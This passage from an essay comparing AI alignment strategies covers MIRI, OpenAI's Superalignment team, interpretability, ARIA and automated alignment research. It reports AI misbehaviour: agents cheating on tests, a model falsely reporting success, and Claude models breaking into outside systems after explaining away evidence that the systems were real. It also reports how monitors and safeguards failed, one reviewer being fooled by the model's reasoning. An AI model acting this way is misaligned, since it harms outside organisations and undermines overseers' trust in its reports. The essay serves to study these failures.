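| Threat of Sabotage: rival countries deter each other from dangerous AI projects | Being able to see and disrupt a project before it gives a rival a decisive advantage | Medium |

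The US National Project is the clearest example of a long chain. It fails if the United States loses its lead, if dangerous capabilities spread, if war breaks out, or if the technology reaches its limits too early. It also fails if the AI is misaligned, if superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage, or if someone uses it to seize power. The project is no more likely to succeed than its least likely step. Barnett and Scher think that losing control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so they would consider the project reckless even if the other six dangers were small.

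Light-Touch is narrower than it seems because the three ways Barnett and Scher describe for it to end well all require alignment to be fairly easy. One country might gain a decisive advantage, defensive technology might protect everyone, or countries might agree to monitor each other's AI projects. People could pursue all three at once, but if there is only a 30% chance that alignment is fairly easy, the chance that at least one works is at most 30%. If the three were independent and each had a 50% chance, at least one would work 88% of the time.

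Threat of Sabotage requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

Barnett and Scher prefer Off Switch and Halt, but they say it would be difficult to achieve and is not a complete strategy. A halt would only buy time, perhaps decades, for researchers to learn how to build superhuman AI safely. The strategy therefore seems to need few conditions partly because it leaves out the steps after the halt, which a fair comparison with Google's plan would have to include. On the other hand, a halt could come about in several ways. Countries could agree to one directly, a US National Project could decide its own strategy was too dangerous, or rivals threatening sabotage could move towards cooperation.

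Planning by branches also shows which work is useful in more than one scenario, and researchers can do that work without knowing which scenario will happen. For example, Barnett and Scher say that research on how much computing power advanced AI will need is relevant to all four scenarios. Better protection against theft of AI models would help both a national project and a halt.

One of Barnett and Scher's roughly 400 research questions is how to plan a project so that its developers either build aligned AI or safely notice that their approach is too dangerous. This would make a deep plan much less risky, because a false assumption could end the project without causing a catastrophe. If a plan has a 43% chance of holding, and its developers would notice 70% of failures in time to stop, the chance of an undetected failure falls from 57% to 17%. They doubt that developers in a race would notice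 failures so reliably, because finding and solving problems both require moving slowly.

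## What happened to programmes that committed to one approach?

MIRI, OpenAI, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and a British government agency have each concentrated people and money on one demanding approach to alignment. None has solved the problem, and at least three have changed course. Their reasons differed too much for all of them to count as the same kind of failure.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

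In 2014 MIRI published Agent Foundations, a research agenda on mathematical questions such as how a system can reason about a larger world that it is part of. In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, which became its largest. Soares explained the thinking behind it, but not the technical details, in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018).

The aim was what Soares called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, for example, he could not make sense of subtracting infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. At 20 he could think clearly about infinity because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. Soares thought that people who talked in 2018 about "aiming" a powerful AI were as confused as the mathematicians of 1700 had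 been about infinity.

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers in a network to improve its answers. Nobody designs the resulting network, so it is hard to tell what goes on inside. MIRI thought a powerful AI built this way would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made great progress on making current systems more robust. It wanted a different way to build capable systems, so that they would be transparent and possible to align from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas. If the work succeeded, they would share what they had learned with whoever was about to build powerful AI.

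For MIRI's approach to work, an alternative to gradient descent had to exist, MIRI had to find it in time, and developers had to be willing to use it. The last condition might have been the hardest. Soares said MIRI was not trying to match machine learning on efficiency or ease of use, so a company in a race would have had good reasons to ignore the result.

Progress was also hard to measure. Soares wrote that the new methods would not soon handle practical tasks such as sorting cat pictures, and that the case for their value rested mainly on abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. His example of success was logical induction, an earlier MIRI result that gave a sensible theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Nobody had been able to write down such a theory a few years before. The result made no practical difference to people who build AI, and MIRI had not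 expected it to. When success is judged this way, it can be hard to tell a slowly succeeding programme from a failing one.

MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a good theory of alignable AI might help other people build more powerful AI. Soares argued that MIRI should publish its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which stores an upper and a lower limit for every number and makes calculations more trustworthy without speeding them up. But he thought they might be more like probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it.

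A more personal reason for secrecy was that researchers at MIRI had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get outside criticism and persuade donors, and he expected MIRI to face most of these difficulties in full.

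According to Soares, nobody at MIRI expected the research to fail soon, and some thought it might eventually lead to ways to tackle every basic alignment problem.

### Three explanations for one failure

Two years later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. A year earlier MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. MIRI was on course to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020 on all its activities, including moving staff during the pandemic.

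Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, whether the subject was too difficult, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another team could succeed with the same plan. If the subject was too difficult, more people or more time might have been enough. If the theory was wrong, extra effort would have achieved nothing. Outsiders are even less able than Soares to tell which explanation is right, because MIRI published so little of the work. This secrecy prevented the field from learning most of what it could have from the failure.

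MIRI stopped the project partly because progress was slow. Soares thought a field working to a deadline should drop a project that is moving too slowly, even if it might eventually succeed. He and several colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

Even when MIRI was most committed to one approach, it also pursued other ideas. Scott Garrabrant was developing Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without fixing in advance where the agent ends and the world begins. Vanessa Kosoy was working on how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration might be false. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI published all of this work, so its smaller projects gave other researchers more to build on than its main project did.

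By late 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own approach but had not become more hopeful about other people's. They were considering hosting a varied collection of projects, since they were now less sure which approach was best. They were also considering committing to an entirely new approach, if they found one with a real chance of success, or carrying some of the old ideas into a new plan.

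According to MIRI (2024), it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved towards policy and public communication in 2023. By then its leaders had become even more doubtful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found policymakers and the public more willing to listen than they expected. Research remained a priority, but ranked below policy and communication.

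The institute has since benefited from the change. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding out how to halt the development of superintelligence, from the overall plan to the details. Its first fundraiser in six years raised about $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Two donors gave another $12.9 million early in 2026. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. An organisation can evidently survive the failure of its main research programme, at least if its supporters care more about the danger than about the method.

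### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI started from nearly the opposite assumption, that aligning superintelligence was fundamentally a machine learning problem and that researchers could study much of it on existing models. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would try to solve the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would co-lead it.

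The team planned to build an AI that was roughly as good as a human at alignment research, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. To align this first AI, the team needed a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AIs helping to evaluate its work. The team then had to check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

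This deep plan followed one route to superintelligence, but its steps could draw on several kinds of oversight and testing. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that a focused, concerted effort could succeed, though it did not guarantee this. Its demanding standard for success included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved.

MIRI based its research on the belief that AI built on current principles would be too opaque to align, while OpenAI based its plan on the expectation that it could align such AI. These assumptions cannot both be true, which is close to Dasgupta and Maskin's case of approaches that exclude each other. A field that had put all its effort into either organisation's approach would have done no work on the alternative.

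### A promise of computing power

OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the effort over the next four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to this. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for specialised chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

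The promise was vague from the beginning. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The amount was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that total had doubled every year, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving alignment only 2.5% of its computing power three years later.

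In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, an early test of weak-to-strong generalisation. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

By then the team had lost its most influential member. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Most of the sources thought the shortage worsened after November, though one said it had existed from the start.

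Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team of about 25 people. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation instead of keeping them isolated (Holmes, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that safety needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones.

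The programme lasted ten of its planned 48 months. Neither Leike nor OpenAI said that its central idea had failed, and the team had hardly begun to test it, so the episode is much better evidence about institutional support than about the idea. Dickens's criticism of Google's plan included the condition that Google would spend enough of its computing power on alignment. OpenAI had publicly made such a promise and, according to Kahn's sources, did not keep it. An estimate of the chance that a company's deep plan will succeed should include the chance that the company stops supporting it.

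A separate team may be especially exposed to this risk because it depends on a few leaders and a company can close it with one decision. If OpenAI had spread the same work across several teams, Sutskever's departure might have done less damage. But outsiders would have found it harder to notice that alignment research was not getting its promised share.

### What became of the idea

Leike went to Anthropic, where he now leads the alignment science team. He co-authored *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments without human direction. The agents worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem the OpenAI team had studied in 2023, and outperformed human researchers.

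In a later study, Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' methods made models safer without reducing their abilities, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

AI can now do some useful alignment research, so another company has achieved part of OpenAI's 2023 plan before the original deadline of July 2027. In both studies, however, the researchers could score the results, and OpenAI's plan eventually needs AI to solve problems whose solutions nobody knows how to score reliably.

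*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, MIRI's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the collapse of OpenAI's team to researchers' concerns about the company's negligence. Its separate objection to the team's idea is that people cannot tell a correct solution to alignment from a flawed one. That objection would apply just as much to a well-funded team at a company that kept all its promises.

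### Understanding a whole network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, piece by piece, the algorithms that a neural network has learned. The most ambitious aim is to understand a network completely, which would let them read an AI's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

The goal depends on accurate explanations of a network remaining simple enough for people to use. Some sceptics think they cannot, because more complex systems need more complex explanations. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, replies that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists have not given up on living things. This comparison offers only limited encouragement, because biologists have learned a great deal that is useful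 without fully understanding any animal, while the ambitious programme aims at full understanding.

Unlike MIRI's project, this effort involved many groups working in the open. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Nanda, who helped found the field and leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had come to think that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking.

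In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent the past year moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would now choose problems that matter directly for making powerful AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and stand in for later safety goals. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the instructions or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new methods only when the simple ones fail. They could still follow their curiosity for a limited time, then use a proxy task to check whether they had found anything useful.

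*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers tried to deal with a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, and a simple form of representation engineering worked better than more complex methods. If simple tools do better on the problems that matter now, a team that continues with complicated ones needs some other reason to think they will eventually be worthwhile.

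When it pivoted, Nanda's team gave up the version of interpretability that Soares thought might solve the hard problem and kept the version he thought was merely helpful. The team would presumably answer that the first version was not going to be achieved.

### The defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the programme was far from dead. He wrote that researchers were finding circuits (small groups of connections in a network that carry out a particular task) that were simpler and more faithful to what the network really does. He cited his own team's work on training networks with far fewer connections, which makes the circuits easier to isolate. Gao also argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on.

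Gao's evidence concerns a somewhat different problem from the original one. A network built to be understandable is easier to understand than one built only to perform well. Building understandable networks brings the ambitious programme closer to MIRI's 2018 aim of making AI transparent from the start, though without giving up gradient descent. It would also require companies to be willing to use such networks for their most capable systems.

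Another reply, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, asks what the new approach is supposed to contribute to an overall solution. Ambitious interpretability might let developers verify that an AI was reporting its beliefs honestly, or find the part of the AI that searches for plans and point it at a goal they chose. Pragmatic interpretability seems only to make other strategies work better. That would still be very valuable if one of those strategies is nearly good enough.

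The sharpest disagreement is over how to measure progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who try to understand a network have to do extra work and then compete on a metric with people who skip it, so the methods that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding. It adds that tools which describe a network's activity in words may satisfy neither side, since they can make up the reasoning they are meant to monitor.

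An approach that works only after passing a high threshold may, until then, score no better on today's proxy tasks than one that will never work. A field that judged everything by immediate usefulness would discard both. But doing without such tests is also dangerous, as MIRI's experience shows. Its researchers judged their progress largely by whether they felt less confused, and after about three years they could not say why the project had failed.

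*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* tries to take something from each side. It argues, like the pragmatists, that research has to stay grounded in data and actual behaviour, but it also argues that both camps miss something and recommends a third approach based on training interpretability tools end to end.

A year after the pivot, researchers are still pursuing both goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes networks designed for interpretability as a possible way to combine the two, because they make a practical change to the model to pursue full understanding. The survey does not settle whether such designs can achieve that understanding. In the short term, they may be a third branch of the field, in which engineers treat interpretability as one more quality to optimise.

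One commenter on Gao's post, *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches and hoped that researchers would not all converge on one. Gao replied that the post was his personal opinion and did not necessarily represent his team. Google's team had claimed only that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach at the margin, which is compatible with others continuing as before.

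### Safeguarded AI and its founder's change of mind

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a plan that relies on mathematical proof. David Dalrymple, who directs its Safeguarded AI programme, wants AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. People first build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI will act, such as an electricity grid, then specify which outcomes are unacceptable and how small their probability must be. The AI has to prove that, according to the model, its proposed actions stay within those limits. A program much simpler than the AI checks the proof, and the operators use only proposals whose proofs pass.

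Like hashing a password, this removes an assumption, because the operators rely on the proof rather than on the AI's motives. But they have to trust the model and the specification. If the model omits some way of causing harm, that harm can happen even when the proof is valid. The plan also requires that proofs be feasible for tasks worth doing, and that operators not bypass the system when it is slow. It is therefore a deep plan, although its proof-checking step may be very reliable.

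In January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it does not depend on Safeguarded AI succeeding. Transformer reports that he thinks current models are better aligned than he expected, which makes him optimistic about using AI systems to help oversee others.

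His new estimate greatly reduces what the plan could achieve. Taking the middle of each range, a plan that worked perfectly would have removed a 45% chance of extinction under his old estimate, but would remove a 6.5% chance under the new one, about a seventh as much. A deep plan can lose much of its value in this way even if nothing has gone wrong with it, because the alternative has improved.

The plan still has a purpose because, as Transformer points out, a 5% chance of extinction could still make AI the greatest threat humanity faces. Dalrymple's estimate is also a personal judgement, based partly on the behaviour of models that people can still supervise. In the same article, Leike said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman. If alignment becomes much harder once they are, a guarantee that does not depend on an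 AI's good intentions would be worth far more than the new estimate implies.

### What four cases can show

None of these cases shows whether the approach would have worked with more time. MIRI's leaders stopped because they thought they were too slow, OpenAI dissolved its team less than a year into a four-year plan, and other researchers are still working on the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Dalrymple changed his mind about the size of the danger, which is little evidence about whether his plan can work.

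Even if we count all four programmes as clear failures, they are weak evidence against deep plans. Suppose an optimist gives each programme a 10% chance of solving alignment and a pessimist gives each 1%. If the programmes are independent, the probability that all four fail is 66% on the optimist's view and 96% on the pessimist's. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the pessimist's a probability of about 59%.

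More diversified programmes have not solved the problem either. Transformer describes real progress from a mixture of methods, including training on human text, building deliberately misaligned models to study, and using AIs to monitor other AIs. But Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, all told Transformer that the hardest part is dealing with systems smarter than humans. If the failure to solve alignment so far ruled out committing to one plan, it would also rule out spreading effort over many.

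All four commitments also took place while the rest of the field was pursuing many other approaches. The cases therefore can't show what would happen if the whole field backed one plan, but they give some idea of what the field would lose. Leike could continue similar work at Anthropic after OpenAI dissolved his team, and Gao and others were still working on full reverse-engineering when Nanda's team gave up on it.

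## Can partial methods be enough without any one being complete?

A combination of partial methods could meet Yudkowsky's minimal standard for a complete approach even if none of its parts did. People who expect such a combination to succeed disagree about whether anyone needs to design it. Some think it only has to work until AI systems can help find something better.

### A catalogue of parts

Nardo proposed a five-stage procedure, called "hodge-podge alignment", for designing an alignment plan from partial methods. The first stage is to list every known alignment method, which Nardo calls primitives, after the basic algorithms that cryptographers combine into larger systems. If a primitive turns out to be broken, an engineer can replace it with another that does the same job.

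In the second stage, researchers describe each method with a type signature, documentation and an implementation. The type signature specifies the method's inputs and outputs. For example, a penalty on large effects takes in a reward function and returns a modified one. The documentation lists what the method is supposed to do, and the implementation is code that should do it.

In the third stage, a computer can list the possible combinations of methods, because the type signatures determine which methods can connect to each other. In the fourth, which Nardo calls the hard step, researchers look for reliable combinations. A combination is reliable if there is a sound argument that it will behave as documented, experiments support the argument, and every smaller combination inside it is also reliable. The fifth stage is to deploy a reliable combination whose documented properties include "everything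 goes well". Engineers could start with a capable but unsafe AI and add methods until it is safe, or start with a safe but useless one and remove methods until it is useful.

Building a complete solution from partial methods has much stricter requirements than piling up unreliable safeguards. Each method can have a modest goal but must achieve it reliably, and somebody has to show that the modest properties together imply the large one. That last step is very hard to check because nobody can define "everything goes well" as precisely as cryptographers can define what an attacker must not be able to do.

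Even a single method can be easy to misread. One commenter asked how it helps to choose at random from the top 1% of actions, since the AI might still pick the highest-scoring action, the one its designers were worried about. With 10,000 possible actions, it would do so about once in 100 choices. That is a large improvement for an AI that makes one important choice, but an AI that makes 1,000 will almost certainly pick that action at least once.

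One reply to Wentworth's objection that most methods fail in the same cases was that a well-built combination should keep every guarantee its parts have. If any single strategy works, engineers can include it, and the combination will work too. This assumes that the other parts don't interfere with it, which Steiner doubted. The reply also gives no reason to prefer combinations, because in that case one complete method would be enough by itself.

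### Engineering without a breakthrough

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, does not expect a single brilliant idea to solve AI safety. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argues that it will need defence in depth, as computer security does, and a lot of infrastructure built beforehand. Discovering a software vulnerability, for instance, is much more useful if there is already a way to send signed updates to everyone's devices. Better practices also spread slowly. Experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a common hash function, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. If researchers waited for a deep solution, they might not be able to deploy it in time.

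Barak expects future AI systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts that an approach with no signs of working today will work later. This reasoning would also rule out any approach that is still below its threshold.

Barak uses aviation to show how reliable a complicated system can become. About one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident. But it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall about a hundredfold, and Barak does not think AI developers have 50 years. The aviation industry also learned from its crashes, and MIRI says AI developers will not be able to learn from failure this way after the first critical try. Barak is less worried about this because he thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

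He also considers detection more important than prevention, since it shifts the advantage from the attacker to the defender. If an AI refuses 95% of dangerous requests, someone who tries 100 times has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one answer. If the AI instead answers everything but a monitor notices 5% of dangerous requests, an attacker who needs 100 answers has only a 0.6% chance of never being noticed. Weak detection can therefore protect better than strong prevention if the harm takes many steps, the detector's misses are independent and somebody responds in time. It would give little protection against an AI that could cause the harm in one step.

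Leventov makes a related argument about human values in his series *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety*. One theory might cover 90% of what people value, a second might bring the total to 95% and a third to 97%. He made up these percentages and says nobody could calculate them. Developers would keep adding theories until everyone with a stake in the system agreed it was good enough.

This works only if the theories have different gaps. Leventov thinks it very unlikely that they all miss the same thing, but he offers no measurement. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked independently and still made the same mistakes surprisingly often. The missing 3% could also be disastrous if a powerful AI pursued the other 97% single-mindedly, because it might sacrifice whatever the theories left out.

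### Long enough to build the next one

Partial methods have much less to do if each AI aligns its own successor, because they only have to keep each AI trustworthy while it works on the next.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues for trying to build AIs that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He would start with empirical work, such as experiments on models, because people can check it more easily than conceptual work. Success could make the conceptual problems easier to solve. He thinks there is a real chance of doing this safely, but also many ways to fail.

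*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how one generation of such a plan might work. Many copies of the current AI, Agent N, work with human researchers on methods for aligning its successor, Agent N+1. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that estimate is low enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the work on Agent N+2.

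For one generation to succeed, several things must be true:

1. Agent N is not sabotaging the research.
2. Agent N and its human colleagues are capable of finding methods that work on Agent N+1.
3. They find these methods before somebody builds Agent N+1 without them.
4. People can tell whether the research is right.
5. They combine the results into an estimate that is not overconfident.
6. The developers hold Agent N+1 back if the estimate is bad.
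7. People will be able to check Agent N+1's own research well enough to repeat the process.

No item on this list requires a method that already works on a superintelligence. The last generation will still need one, so the argument is only that a complete approach can come later. If that is right, people do not have to find that approach by themselves or choose now which line of research will lead to it.

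Partial methods can also fail quite often without breaking the chain, as long as people notice the failures. Researchers who know an attempt has failed can stop and try again, but if they wrongly believe it worked, they deploy a misaligned AI. Suppose attempts are independent, and each works with probability s and fails unnoticed with probability u. If developers try again after every failure they notice, a generation eventually succeeds with probability s / (s + u).

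| An attempt works | It fails unnoticed | One generation succeeds | Five in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 74% |
| 80% | 1% | 99% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 99% | 94% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 33% |

The methods in the third row work only one time in five, but over five generations they do much better than those in the first row. For this plan, a method that reveals failures can be more useful than one that prevents them. However, the methods in the third row need about five attempts per generation, compared with just over one for those in the first.

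Barak doubts there will be time to pause while AI solves the alignment problem. He expects AI capabilities to advance unevenly at several competing companies, so he thinks powerful agents will already be in wide use by the time an AI can do expert safety research. He would therefore devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power to safety throughout AI development.

Recent evidence supports his worry about time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Most of the acceleration came from AI assistance, though human researchers remained in control. If this continues, each generation will leave about half as much time for failed attempts, unless AI speeds up alignment research just as much.

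### An AI that is already dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main reply is that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Direct proposals for solving it tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence, and scientists have made only a little progress towards that in 70 years. An AI that could supply this understanding would also be capable of strategy and deception. They therefore deny that any AI is both strong enough to meet the list's second condition and weak enough for partial methods to guarantee the first.

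This is a good objection to asking one AI for the whole solution. In a chain, Agent N only has to align Agent N+1, so the objection is weaker if alignment gets harder gradually and each agent faces a problem close to its own level. But if most of the difficulty comes at a sharp left turn, the last agent before the turn has to solve nearly all of it, and the objection applies to that agent in full. So the disagreement about delegation is partly an older one about whether a sharp left turn will happen.

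Current models show that AI can be useful and somewhat dangerous without being catastrophic. In 2026 Claude models carried out alignment research, and some broke into outside computer systems. METR still agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research, so the risk may not stay low for long.

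### Research that nobody can check

Yudkowsky and Soares's second reply is that people cannot tell correct solutions from flawed ones. They do not think the field has shown that it can recognise good plans even when humans write all of them, nobody is trying to deceive anyone and there are years to think. A developer who keeps asking an AI for new plans until no flaws are visible may end up with a plan whose flaws are harder to see.

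Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming the AI is deceptive. Training an AI to produce research that people approve of removes only the mistakes people notice. AI may also make mistakes no human would make, use arguments no human can follow, and produce far more work than anyone can review carefully. Current models already make many errors on hard tasks. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat 45% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

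Correct research can mislead too, if people combine it badly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, then reads ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the results would look equally reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and another ten papers resting on the same assumption would barely change it.

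Carlsmith proposes starting with research that is easier to check, which leaves the problem of how to move on to harder questions. Researchers could train AIs on checkable tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or divide a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider these the leading options but think both have unsolved problems. They also propose ways to measure how serious the checking problem is. For example, non-experts could use AI help on questions that experts can grade, or an AI could work on research projects that people finished after its training cutoff. Such tests could give a first estimate of how often reviewers miss an error, the most important figure in the table of generations.

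### AI researchers with a score to beat

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents corrected ten common alignment failures. The study is a good test of the easier kind of research. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents then read each other's results and tried again.

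Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is more telling than the direct comparison.

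In the study, the variety of methods the agents tried was unrelated to how well they did, but the variety of tests mattered. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find improvements that generalised, and several imperfect measures together gave better guidance than one.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers excluded these runs, but any cheating their monitoring missed would remain in the results.

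Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could measure them. They contrast this work with problems such as uncovering a model's hidden knowledge, where people would have to judge the research without benchmark scores.

### How the layers held in 2026

Leading AI companies already combine many partial methods, and their system cards (the reports they publish with new models) show how well the combinations work. In its June 2026 release announcement for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

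On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it reported four incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking skills, gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

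Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment. The models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. When researchers edited the record of its incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other AIs or tried to conceal their actions.

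Several layers of defence failed at once. The isolation was faulty, the audit before release gave no warning, and the models' training did not make them stop. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the isolation when it needed several defences.

Anthropic then tested whether safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

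| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks hacking requests | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Check on each action before the model takes it | Probably effective (denied 66% of actions) | Unreliable (denied 7%) | Probably effective (denied 55%) |
| AI review of the record afterwards, including the model's reasoning | Would have missed it (flagged about 1% of actions) | Would have caught it | Would have caught it (flagged about 50%) |

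The AI reviewer missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation, so the same mistake defeated both the model's own restraint and the reviewer. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the reviewer flagged about half of the actions. But without the reasoning, it missed the internal research model's incident, which it had caught only because the model remarked on the harm it was causing. Neither version of the review would have caught all three incidents alone, but using both would have.

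This is the best recent evidence for combining methods, though it comes from three incidents that the testers already knew about. But the filter that stopped everything blocks so much hacking activity that developers cannot leave it on while they measure a model's hacking skills. Nardo expected this conflict between safety and competence.

Anthropic had faced the same conflict during training. It made one version of Mythos 5 with extra training on tasks where the right response was to accept failure, and one without. The version without the extra training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the training was a mistake. Automated monitors also correctly flagged some training tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

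### Better scores and more suspicious models

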